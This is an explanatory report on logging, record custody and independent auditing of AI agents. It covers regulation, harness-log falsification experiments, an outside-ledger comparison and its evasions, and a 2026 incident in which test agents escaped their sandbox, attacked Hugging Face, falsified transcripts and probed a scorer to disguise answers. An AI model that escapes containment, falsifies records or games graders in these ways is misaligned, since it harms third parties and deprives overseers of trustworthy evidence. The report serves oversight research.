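A rejected job applicant may not suspect discrimination until a year later. By then the six-month retention period would have ended, and the employer could lawfully have deleted the log of her application unless another law required keeping it. The documents kept for ten years would describe how the system was supposed to work, but not what it did with her application.

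Article 12 also doesn't require hash chains, outside timestamps or any other means of detecting changes to the logs. Two draft standards cover logging in more detail: ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logs for AI systems, and prEN 18229-1, a European one that also covers transparency and human oversight. A company that follows a recognised European standard can presume that it meets the matching parts of the act. If the final European standard doesn't require tamper-evident logs, few companies will have a legal reason to build them.

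Under Article 73 of the act, a provider must tell the authorities about a serious incident before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. This protects the system itself, which may be the best remaining evidence if the logs are poor.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework and, for each new model, a report on its risks. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which makes it riskier to edit a policy silently. They may redact trade secrets and security details but must keep the unredacted text for five years.

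The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical incidents, normally within 15 days, and regular summaries of the risks of models that developers use internally. But the law does not require developers to store their raw test results with anyone else. The fictional developer could therefore publish a summary that mentions its three passes, and the state would receive no file listing the other two tests.

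New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, went further than California's law. It required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act much closer to California's, though developers have only 72 hours to report an incident. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

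### How brokers have to store their records

US securities law offers an older and stricter model. Broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, also write and store the records that regulators use to check on them. From 1997, SEC rule 17a-4 required firms that stored these records electronically to use a format that nobody could rewrite or erase, which the industry calls WORM ("write once, read many").

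The rule also required that an outside company be able to retrieve the firm's electronic records and promise the SEC in writing to provide them on request. A regulator could therefore get the files even if the firm had shut down or its managers refused to cooperate.

In October 2022 the SEC relaxed both requirements. A firm may now use ordinary rewritable storage if its system keeps an audit trail that records every change and deletion, when it happened, who made it if a person did, and enough information to recreate the original. The firm may also name one of its own senior executives, instead of an outside company, to provide the records.

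Firms had complained that WORM storage was outdated and that some of them kept it only to satisfy the rule, separately from the systems they worked with. The audit trail is more convenient and can show how a record changed, but the firm runs the software that writes it. An executive who works for the firm is also a weaker safeguard than an outsider when the whole firm is under suspicion. The SEC, which had 25 years of experience with the stricter rule, still judged self-custody under these conditions to be good enough.

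However, brokers are easier to check than AI developers. Every trade has another party, and exchanges and clearing houses keep their own records of it. If a broker erases its record of a sale, the buyer still has the shares. An AI developer's internal test has no other party to hold separate evidence of it.

The larger problem for the SEC was messages that never reached the archive, because bankers and traders discussed business on WhatsApp and by text on their own phones. In September 2022 the SEC announced penalties of more than $1.1 billion against 16 Wall Street firms for failing to preserve such messages. Unalterable storage had protected only the messages that staff sent through official channels.

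### Self-custody under penalty

The case for leaving records with the company is strongest for user data. The New York order made OpenAI keep conversations that users had deleted, and giving an outside custodian a second copy would have created another opportunity for theft. Companies also have legitimate secrets, such as their training methods, and a central archive of attack logs from every AI laboratory would be an attractive target for hackers. Moving large training datasets or years of logs to another organisation would also be expensive.

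Under this approach, the law lets companies keep their files and punishes those that falsify or destroy them. It works if the expected punishment exceeds the gain. If a company gains G from hiding a record, faces a penalty F, and has a probability p of being caught, it will be deterred when

p × F > G.

The EU AI Act allows fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company, for answering authorities' requests with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €100 million. Suppose it gains €20 million by hiding two failed tests and launching a model on time. The fine deters it only if the chance of discovery is above 20%. If the chance is 5%, the expected fine is €5 million, so lying is profitable. In California the maximum is $1 million per violation, so a single violation could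 be profitable even if the developer was certain to be caught.

In the EU, breaking the main duties on high-risk systems can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, three times the percentage for misleading the authorities about it. A company that has broken one of those duties may therefore have less to fear from the extra fine for lying than from the fine it would face if it confessed. Criminal liability, lost customers or an employee who might talk could change that calculation. SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers, which should raise p without requiring anyone to store the company's files.

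Raising the fines would be simple, but it is harder to change the probability of discovery, which nobody knows. The Cruise dispute became public because other agencies had seen a video, the Tesla dispute because a car's computer survived, and the OpenAI dispute because an old paper named the missing datasets. Cases in which no evidence survived outside the company do not appear in court records, so these three cannot show how often concealment succeeds.

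Regulators could raise the odds of detecting altered or missing records without taking the files. Rules like Article 12 could cheaply require developers to send an outsider a hash or a daily count of tests. Most objections about cost and privacy concern the *contents* of records, so they apply much less to this requirement. If a developer left a failed test out of the count, a court would still need other evidence that the test had taken place.

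## Logs written by an AI agent's own software, 2025–2026

A failed test that a developer runs on its own computers may leave no trace anywhere else. An AI agent leaves more to check, because it has to send requests to a model and run commands on a computer, both of which an outsider could record. Hardly anyone does this yet, so in most cases the only record comes from the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools.

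Take a coding agent that has to repair a faulty program. It works in a loop:

1. The harness sends the model the task and the conversation so far.
2. The model replies with text or with a tool call, such as a request to run the program's tests.
3. The harness runs the tests and collects the output.
4. It adds the reply and the output to the conversation, saves both in its record, and starts again.

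Everything in the record passes through the harness. If the harness drops a reply, or changes "2 failed" to "2 passed" before saving it, a later reader has nothing to compare the record with.

Dai and colleagues examined the source code of 16 agent programs, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. The best three kept a log that the harness only adds to, and one of these had a checksum that the harness computed itself. Fourteen of the 16 either kept no lasting record of a session or rewrote or deleted that record in normal use.

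Language models did most of this audit. One read the code and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company agreed with 15 of the 16 verdicts and gave partial credit on the last. People checked only the verdicts on other features, and agreed with 26 of 33. The audit left out Anthropic's Claude Code because its source isn't public.

The researchers then added a hash chain to the coding agent aider's record of its own runs and made aider's harness falsify that record. In 14 runs, the harness left out the model's first reply. In another 14, it added a closing statement the model had never written, saying that the agent had re-run the tests and "every test passes". The chain verified in all 28 runs because it covered whatever the harness wrote.

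### Gaps that nobody intended

The gaps in SWE-agent's records arose without tampering. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made 412 tool calls in 28 SWE-agent runs, and 37 of them (9%) were missing from the records. SWE-agent had rejected 21 because the model sent several calls at once, and 14 because they included a disallowed setting. Dai and colleagues could not explain the other two.

How often SWE-agent produces misleading records depends on the model. It did so in 4 of 28 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 of 28 with DeepSeek V4 and 15 of 28 with GPT-5.5. (The GPT-5.5 count leaves out four other records that also had gaps.) A company that switches models can therefore make its records worse without changing the software that writes them.

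Entries can also disappear when several programs write to one log at the same time. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, measured this in a system that logs what an agent asks to do and what happens next:

| Programs writing at once | Entries lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

Twelve lines were also damaged. The software that read the log skipped damaged lines without warning, so a user would not have known that anything was missing. A lock that let only one program write at a time prevented any loss in every repetition, but each entry took about 4.5 times as long to write. The tests ran on a single Windows computer, so the percentages will differ elsewhere.

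Gaps like these don't prove intent, but their pattern can still be informative. Suppose the fictional developer tells the regulator that this fault swallowed the results of tests 2 and 4. If each result had a 31.3% chance of disappearing, independently of the others, the chance of losing exactly the two failures and keeping all three passes would be

0.313² × 0.687³ ≈ 0.032.

That is about 3%, or below 1% at the two-program rate. The probability that the developer is honest is a different figure, because it also depends on how likely the developer was to lie in the first place. But the regulator would have good reason to ask why the fault left every pass intact, and to look for damaged lines around the missing results.

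### What readers notice

An auditor without a second record could still try to spot a false one by reading it closely. To test this, Dai and colleagues collected records from five coding agents working on 14 small programming tasks. A script copied 115 of the records and made one change to each copy, either removing an entry, changing one (for example, by turning a failed test into a passed one) or adding something that never happened. The researchers improved the script until a model that saw the original and the copy side by side could no longer reliably tell which was which.

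Three models and 20 people then judged the records one at a time. Three people read each record, and the majority decided:

| Reader | Altered records called altered | Unaltered records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| People | 37% | 10% |

Gemini flagged 85% of altered records, but it also flagged about 42% of unaltered ones. If an auditor had 1,000 records and 50 were altered, Gemini would flag about 43 of the altered records and about 396 of the unaltered ones at these rates. Claude would flag about 24 altered records and 49 unaltered ones, so about two-thirds of its flags would be false.

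DeepSeek detected 80% of the added entries but only 22% of the removed ones. The difference was smaller for Claude (66% and 39%) and for people (46% and 35%). Large changes were no easier to detect than small ones.

These figures may overstate how well the readers could spot altered logs. When the script changed a test verdict, it left the detailed error message in place, and a more careful forger would have changed that too. But the people who read the logs were volunteers the researchers knew, and professional auditors might do better.

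When asked directly whether aider's falsified records were faithful, Claude objected to the invented closing statement in all 14 cases, but when asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted the statement as the agent's report in all 14. Missing replies were harder to detect. Claude called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek called 8 of the 14 incomplete records unfaithful, and 11 of 14 honest ones.

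In 74% to 91% of runs with the record, the three models correctly named the fault the agent had been trying to repair. But they overstated how well their evidence was supported. The researchers asked them to quote the passages they relied on and to mark which were corroborated, meaning they rested on more than the agent's own words. Claude marked 87% of its quotations as corroborated when 69% were. For Gemini the figures were 96% and 41%, and for DeepSeek 94% and 48%.

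Even the label "corroborated" was generous, since it included test output that the harness itself had saved. Only 16% to 22% of the quotations came from material written outside the harness. A company that uses a model to audit its agents' logs could get a correct diagnosis of a bug but a misleading account of how well the evidence supports it.

### Comparing two accounts

Dai and colleagues therefore built a second record, which they call a *ledger*, and used a program to compare it with the harness's record. The ledger takes its entries from two places that the harness has to use. A relay between the harness and the model logs every request and reply. Software around the agent's working environment logs every program that starts and every file that changes. The harness can't write to the ledger, which has its own hash chain and timestamps from an outside source.

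A program splits the harness's record into single replies, tool calls and tool outputs, and compares these with the ledger in both directions. Suppose the ledger L and the record R contain:

- L = {run the tests, "2 failed", edit the parser, "1 failed"}
- R = {run the tests, "2 failed", edit the parser, "all passed"}

The first check detects omissions by looking for entries in L that are missing from R, and it finds the entry "1 failed". The second detects fabrications by looking for entries in R that are missing from L, and it finds the entry "all passed". A rewrite can show up in both checks, as it does here, because the old text is missing from R and the new text is missing from L.

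Real harnesses also write some entries themselves, such as error messages, which may not appear in the ledger in the same form. The comparison needs a list of exemptions for these entries, and how often it raises false alarms depends heavily on that list.

The tests became harder as they went on:

| Records | Alterations found | Honest records flagged as containing false entries |
|---|---|---|
| aider, falsifying its record as it ran | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
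| Five formats, runs with DeepSeek V4, new to the checks | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Three formats, runs with GPT-5.5, all rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| The other two formats, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The single false alarm in the second row makes the comparison look too accurate, because the researchers added some of the exemptions after reading those records. With only the exemptions they had named beforehand, the comparison flagged 37 of the 115 honest records.

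The third row is better evidence because the researchers saved the rules and exemptions in their code repository before the first of these runs in November 2026. None of the 84 honest records triggered a false alarm. With this sample size, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.5% at 95% confidence, or somewhat higher because the runs share the same 14 tasks. The checks also flagged all 199 honest records that the researchers compared with the ledger of a different task, so they were not too lax to flag anything.

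The first check also reported missing entries in 15 of the 84 honest records. These reports were correct, because SWE-agent had dropped calls in all 15, and the check failed to detect similar gaps in four more records. An auditor who treated every reported gap as concealment would have been wrong in all 15 cases.

The last row depends partly on a scoring script that the researchers corrected after seeing the result. The script they had registered could not read one agent's database properly and found only three of its eight omissions, while the corrected script found all eight.

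In another test, a model was given the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked to add a false entry that would pass. All 65 attempts with new text failed. In another 35 attempts, the model copied a genuine sentence to a different place, and all 35 passed. A harness could use this method to move an early "all tests pass" to the end of a run whose last test had failed. A stricter version of the check lets each model reply or tool call in the ledger support only one entry in the record. It stopped every attempt in a second round, but also flagged 2 of 21 genuine records from the agent cline.

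Delay and storage are weak reasons not to keep such a ledger. The relay delayed each call to the model by about a millisecond. The ledger needed to hold only slightly more data than the records it checked, though the working version took up 2.78 times as much space.

### What the ledger cannot see

A harness can mislead the model as well as the reader. Dai and colleagues built one that replaced the output of a failed test with a false passing summary and sent that to the model. The summary therefore also went into the ledger, and the two accounts agreed.

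The check could still detect the lie from the working environment's log, which recorded the test program's *exit code*. This is the number a program returns when it finishes to show whether it succeeded. The check found a failure code in all 11 runs where the harness disguised a failed test, and it raised no alarm in 14 honest runs.

In two of the dishonest runs, the agent finished without fixing the fault in the program. Claude correctly reported that the fault remained when it read only the harness's record. When it was also given the ledger, it reported both times that the agent had fixed the fault. Two cases are a small sample, but they show how a second record can make a lie more convincing if it also contains the lie.

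An exit code can show that a test failed but not which test, and it would not show what an agent wrote in an email. This limitation matters most at the end of a run, because the harness never sends the last tool output back to the model. One of the two alterations that the checks missed with GPT-5.5 changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in that last output.

The comparison also leaves out instructions the harness attributes to a user, because the ledger has no independent source for them. A harness could therefore invent a user's permission for a risky command. The checks would not detect this, even though the record of that permission is the entry a company would most want after an accident.

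All of this assumes that the operator, the party that runs the agent and keeps the ledger, is honest. A dishonest operator could rewrite both accounts to match. For the 84 runs with GPT-5.5, the researchers asked the model's provider for its stored copies of all 708 calls, and each matched the ledger exactly. For two other agents, the provider returned copies of only 192 of 268 calls and 234 of 316. These copies give no protection when the company under suspicion runs both the agent and the model, as large AI developers often do.

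### One claim about March

Zhao asks more generally which records an auditor would need to confirm a claim about an agent. The claim has to be specific first. "A person approves every external email" omits the period it covers, what counts as approval, and whose records would confirm or refute it. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems but doesn't specify these details either.

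The firm in Zhao's teaching case therefore replaces the claim with a narrower one about every email with an attachment that its agent sent outside the firm in March. Before sending, a signed-in person must have approved a permission that names the recipient and contains the hash of the attachment. The auditor compares the logs of the agent, the permission server and the mail gateway:

| Email | What the logs contain | Finding |
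|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | The server recorded an approval, and the gateway then delivered the same file to the same person | Followed the policy |
| tx-23 | The agent recorded a confirmation in its chat window, but the server's complete log has no permission | Broke the policy |
| tx-31 | The agent named no permission, and the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable |
| A fourth email | The gateway delivered it, but the agent's log doesn't mention it and the server has no permission for it | Undecidable |

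The confirmation for tx-23 doesn't count because the agent's own software wrote it, and the policy requires permission from the server. It is still impossible to tell whether the agent sent the fourth email, because people also use its email account and one of them may have sent it.

The claim as a whole can be *contradicted*, *supported* or *undecidable*. One proven violation contradicts it, even if other records are missing. To support it, the auditor needs evidence that the logs captured every relevant email and that each email followed the policy.

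### Two histories with the same log

Zhao proves that an agent's own log can never support such a claim. The proof treats the agent and the team that runs it as a single audited party, which writes its own log and may omit actions but doesn't invent any. It also assumes that outside writers, such as the gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the audited party can't change their records.

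A rule for reaching verdicts is *sound* if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one. Consider two possible histories of March:

- **History 1.** The agent sends emails a and b, both with permission, and logs both.
- **History 2.** The agent sends a, b and c. Email c has no permission, and the agent leaves it out of the log.

The log contains a and b in both histories, so a rule that uses only this log must return the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong for the second history and "contradicted" for the first, so a sound rule must return "undecidable".

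Signatures and hash chains don't change this. With the notation used earlier, the log's hashes are

- h₁ = H(a, "GENESIS")
- h₂ = H(b, h₁)

in both histories. The signature on h₂ is valid in both, and a witness who stored h₂ on the day would have stored the same value. The argument also works for a log of any length, because the agent could always have taken one more forbidden action and left it out. This is why better protection of the entries can't establish that the log is complete.

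The proof is short and relies mainly on the assumption that the audited party may leave things out. It also sets a strict standard, since a sound rule can never be wrong. An auditor who accepts a small risk of error does not have to meet that standard. Suppose the gateway secretly sends the auditor a random tenth of all emails. If the agent hid 30 forbidden emails, the chance that none of them is in the sample is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The sample would still miss a single hidden email nine times out of ten. Zhao's method does not include sampling, but it would be a reasonable choice for an auditor who cares more about habitual violations than isolated ones.

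If the auditor instead gets the gateway's full log, email c appears in the second history but not in the first, so the records differ. That entry, together with a complete permission log and proof that the agent sent c, is enough to contradict the claim. No further record could change this, because the agent sent the email without permission.

The claim is harder to support because the auditor has to rule out every hidden violation. The auditor can use the gateway's log to do that only if every external email has to pass through the gateway. The auditor then has to match each delivery to a permission. One unexplained delivery among a thousand leaves the claim undecided.

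Contradiction can still be difficult. To show that tx-23 had no permission, the auditor needs the permission server's complete log for the whole period when someone could have approved it. If the firm had lost an hour of that log, as it did for tx-31, the missing hour might have contained an approval. The auditor would not need a permission log if the policy simply banned the agent from emailing anyone outside the firm, because one such delivery traced to the agent would prove a violation.

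### When the second writer is wrong

Zhao's results depend on accurate outside writers, but real ones make mistakes. Suppose the permission server lost entries at the rate Jing measured with two programs writing at once. If the agent sent 200 emails in March, all with permission, about 19 would appear to have none. An auditor who assumed the log was complete would wrongly accuse the firm of a violation for each of them. Numbering the permissions consecutively would reveal most of the missing entries.

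The ledger that Dai and colleagues built also had faults, so an auditor can't assume that an outside record is correct when it disagrees with the agent's own. One run produced a record with 4.5 million unusual characters, which crashed both programs that wrote the ledger, and the researchers had to rebuild that run's chain from files on disk. In another set of runs, the ledger's software could not read some malformed tool calls that the agent had repaired and saved, so genuine entries looked invented.

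The assumption that the audited party never invents an action is also too generous, since aider's closing statement reported one that never happened. The proof still holds, because a party that can invent entries as well as omit them makes its own log even less reliable. But an auditor would have to check the log for both invented and omitted entries before using it as evidence.

The email case also gives the firm a reason to omit entries. The gateway shows that someone used the agent's account to send tx-23, but people also use that account. The auditor knows that the agent sent the email only because the agent's own log includes it. If the agent had left it out, tx-23 would look just like the fourth email, and the verdict would improve for the firm from "contradicted" to "undecidable". Zhao recommends that the gateway record which program sent each email, which would remove the advantage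 of omitting entries.

The agent must also be unable to get around the second writer. A mail gateway, for example, doesn't record a document that the agent uploads to a file-sharing site. In their runs with GPT-5.5, Dai and colleagues closed such routes by giving the agent a network whose only exit was the relay to the model, and no connection bypassed it.

This kind of isolation can break the agent. In an earlier trial, aider could no longer download a list of model settings, so it fell back on a much lower limit on reply length, and seven runs ended after a single call. The researchers set the limit by hand and repeated the test. That was a small fix, but aider needed only a model and some files. An agent that answers customers or pays invoices needs access to email, websites and other companies' systems, and each of those routes would need its own recorder.

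## What independent custody requires, and the Hugging Face investigation of 2026

An agent that gets out of its test environment may leave the best record of its conduct on other people's computers. This happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in breaking into software. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and out of contact with one another. The agents got online through a server that supplied them with software packages, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents that used the same server as a message board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

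### What each company recorded

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by an autonomous agent system, with more than 17,000 recorded events. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know which model the agents used. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still referred only to an "AI agent framework".

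OpenAI describes in its technical report how it made the connection. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI staff to investigate their agents' activity, and the next day they found Hugging Face credentials in an outside storage account that the agents had used. During its own investigation, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced its agents' involvement on 21 July.

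If OpenAI had missed the alert or chosen to keep quiet, Hugging Face would still have had a record of the attack with an OpenAI server's name in it.

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a longer account by Hugging Face that covers about 17,600 actions. Willison (2026) linked to this account on 28 July, about a month before OpenAI published its report. Hugging Face reconstructed the actions from logs that the agent had left on an outside computer. It also used its own logs, according to the security company HiddenLayer. Hugging Face's own logs matter because the agent's side wrote the others.

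Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found OpenAI's report notably less technical than Hugging Face's, which contains code and evidence from the company's systems. OpenAI's report is almost all text and leaves out the prompt its researchers gave the agents.

Hugging Face's records were less useful for establishing motive. The company believed the agents wanted to steal the solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the agents' written reasoning, concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make their answers look honestly earned. An outside record of actions can prove a break-in happened, but an investigator may need the developer's own files to find out why.

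### The terms of the outside investigation

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let three outside researchers examine some of those files. They were Wijk and Cotra of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

OpenAI set the period for the transcripts as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all of those it supplied dated from 7 July or later. This explains why Casar and Blumenthal gave different figures for what the researchers saw. Casar gave the full period OpenAI allowed, while Blumenthal gave a single week, roughly the period that most of the transcripts came from.

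The agreement listed seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how the agents worked together and whether they hid what they were doing. OpenAI asked for one of them: whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The two sides left out whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how well the company had investigated.

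The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and spoke with nine of its researchers. They took no fee but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had also closed that model to its own researchers.

METR had asked for much more the day before the agreement. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. It expected a full investigation to take weeks or months. OpenAI granted the interviews and, eventually, most of the transcripts for one week.

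OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the researchers' report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The private version quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. To protect trade secrets, OpenAI limited the public version to 30 such quotations, and the researchers paraphrased some of the others. The researchers kept one useful protection, a statement on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and the researchers changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

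Wijk and colleagues disclose another pressure in a footnote. They knew their report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They write that such considerations "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process", but that they stand by their claims and conclusions.

### How complete the records were

On the first visit, from 29 to 31 July, OpenAI initially gave the researchers about 80 transcripts and a partial copy of the message board. When they asked for more, they received about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, a full copy of the board's 1.2 million entries, most of which were fragments of files. In their first draft, the researchers warned that they could not draw confident conclusions.

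On 3 August they sent OpenAI a list of the data they would need to be sure they had seen everything relevant. They offered to continue without that data if they could describe the gaps, and OpenAI chose that option because collecting the data would take too long.

On the second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the researchers measured the gaps in the transcripts by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers found transcripts for only three of these. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for matches that the search had missed, the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

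OpenAI had picked these transcripts by searching for signs of an intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. On 13 August the researchers sent a second, more detailed request, and this time OpenAI agreed to most of it. For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, it used a simple search for any agent that had touched the main message board, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. The researchers then traced another 100 random messages:

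| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the moment of writing | 93 |
| Found the likely agent but not the moment | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

These are the totals in the text. The detailed breakdown adds up to 101, so one of its figures must be off by one. The researchers concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board that week. With a sample of 100, the true share could be between about 86% and 97%.

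The test works because the board and the transcripts recorded the same events separately. But OpenAI supplied both, so the test could not reveal an agent missing from both. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, though the researchers found only small and obvious cases.

The researchers knew much less about the time before 7 July. OpenAI told them that switching to a fresh server on 6 July had erased the earlier messages, but it wrote in its report that staff had preserved the old server's storage on 5 July. Both statements can be true if the new server started empty and the old disks survived, in which case the messages may still exist. The researchers saw one transcript from before the switch and had to accept OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps. They could not ask about the discrepancy because they did not see OpenAI's report until it came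 out, alongside their own, on 26 August.

### Criticism and reply

Critics objected to calling this investigation independent. OpenAI had chosen the dates, agreed on the questions and edited the result, and it could decide whether to invite the same people again. The researchers had six days, far too little time to read transcripts that often ran to many millions of tokens, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had powered about 5% of the agents in the incident.

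Wijk and colleagues concede much of this. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, its summary failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. They saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they are not confident they would have noticed.

They reply that people could not have done the work by hand in the time available, and that OpenAI answered questions openly and invited them back twice when the data proved incomplete. In a summary with the same title as the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) calls the exchange an "excellent precedent".

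The critics are right about the terms, but that doesn't make the findings false. Many of the findings embarrass OpenAI, and the 30% figure came out because the researchers kept asking about completeness. More seriously, the terms limited what the three could look for. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell what a search of May, early June or late July would have found.

Choosing an independent tool to read the records is easier. Hugging Face analysed its logs on its own computers with GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, because commercial services had refused to process the attack material. An investigator could use the same method to avoid depending on the developer's model, but would have far more to read than the roughly 17,000 events in Hugging Face's logs.

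### A record that the subject cannot rewrite

An arrangement works only if it is in place before anything goes wrong, since better terms in August would not have produced records that nobody had made in July.

Selective omission can be exposed only if someone outside the developer's control records the same events, and neither the agents nor the staff can bypass that recorder. Zhao's proof about the email agent shows why the developer's own log is not enough. Hugging Face kept a second record by accident, and it covered only what the agents did on Hugging Face's systems.

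OpenAI's package server was in roughly the right place to record the agents' activity, since they depended on it for software. But agents gained administrator rights on it in late June. Many of them also shared one login until OpenAI changed this in early July, so the server's records alone would often not have been enough to identify which agent did what. A proper recorder would run on a separate machine that only the custodian could log in to, and each agent would have its own identity. For ordinary safety tests, the custodian could at least run a meter on the computing cluster to count the tests.

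Records are much harder to revise if copies leave the developer quickly. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a week after the end of the period it had set. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to the system that ran the board, so they could probably have deleted or edited messages. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that any agent did, but cannot rule it out.

Hourly checkpoints sent to an outsider would have settled the question, because anyone could have tested the copy of 20 July against the checkpoint from the evening of 13 July. If several witnesses had signed each checkpoint, OpenAI also could not have given the researchers and a regulator different versions of the board. But a checkpoint can only reveal that a message has disappeared, not restore it, so the most important records need a full copy held by an outsider.

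Backdating requires control of a clock or a signing key. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct these in the time available. The researchers estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example in a reply from a website. To check the method, they hid known times and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, but the worst estimate was about nine hours off. They also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions, so part of the check relied on the company they were investigating. They would not have needed the estimates or OpenAI's help if an outside clock had stamped each action.

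Signing keys also have to be out of the agents' reach. During the incident, agents obtained a key that a server used to sign administrator passes, and the server accepted the passes they made with it. If the key for signing logs had been on the same server, a valid signature would not have shown that a log was genuine. The custodian should therefore hold the log-signing key and sign each entry when it arrives.

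### Who chooses the evidence and publishes the result

A developer can hand over complete and truthful transcripts and still mislead by choosing which ones. OpenAI's first selection left out about 70% of the relevant activity, although nothing suggests that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone. To prevent such omissions, the investigator needs a numbered list of all runs, which the custodian finalizes before anyone knows which runs will be sampled.

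Suppose 2% of 50,000 runs contain something the developer wants to hide. A random sample of 300 would include at least one of them with probability

1 − 0.98³⁰⁰ ≈ 99.8%.

If only one run does, the chance falls to 0.6%. The investigator therefore also needs to search the whole collection and follow leads outside the original dates. OpenAI said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to the package server on that day. The terms did not allow the researchers to check whether that was the first time.

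A developer can also get the same omissions less directly, by controlling the investigator's job. Wijk and colleagues took no fee, but, as their footnote acknowledges, the hope of another invitation can influence people much as a fee does. Free credits add to the dependence, because a small non-profit might struggle to find another $400,000 for computing. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, which a public body would use to hire investigators at a rate that doesn't depend on what they find. The same body would have to approve any dismissal, so that a developer couldn't keep changing auditors until it found one as inattentive as WoSign's.

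A developer with a veto over publication can remove at the last step whatever it failed to leave out earlier. A veto can also create a kind of split view, in which the developer and the investigators have one version and the public has another. Some cuts are necessary for security, but somebody other than the developer should decide disputed ones, the published text should mark each cut, and a regulator should receive the full version. The redaction notes in the August report do part of this.

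One critic asked for the kind of access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has. When this US agency investigates a plane crash, the manufacturer can supply engineers and comment on the facts but doesn't decide what the agency publishes.

Investigators also need continued access to the evidence. Wijk and colleagues could not confirm which agent had assigned one important task because they were no longer at OpenAI's offices when they added that passage. They had also forgotten some of the searches from their first visit. If a custodian keeps the records for a fixed number of years, another team can check the work, and the developer cannot avoid questions by saying it lost a file.

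The custodian has to limit how much it keeps to protect privacy. It can store transcripts of tests with invented users for years, but it should normally keep customers' conversations out of the archive or remove them after a short time. It can delete the contents of a personal record and keep the hash, which still shows that the record existed and when it arrived.

### Embedded evaluators and outside auditors

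In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic committed to doing so, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had pledged the same for OpenAI. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord that has no legal force. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

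The table compares these promises with the August investigation. "Possible" means that the arrangement could meet the requirement if the company agreed to it.

| Requirement | METR and Redwood, August 2026 | Embedded evaluators | Auditors under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second writer that nobody can bypass | Not met, since OpenAI supplied both main sets of records | Possible, if evaluators run their own recorder | Unlikely, if auditors arrive after the events |
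| Prompt outside copies | Not met | Possible, if copies may leave the company | Possible |
| Keys and clock outside the developer's control | Not met | Possible | Possible |
| Investigator sets scope and sampling | Partly met, because the researchers' requests shaped the last sample | Possible | Possible |
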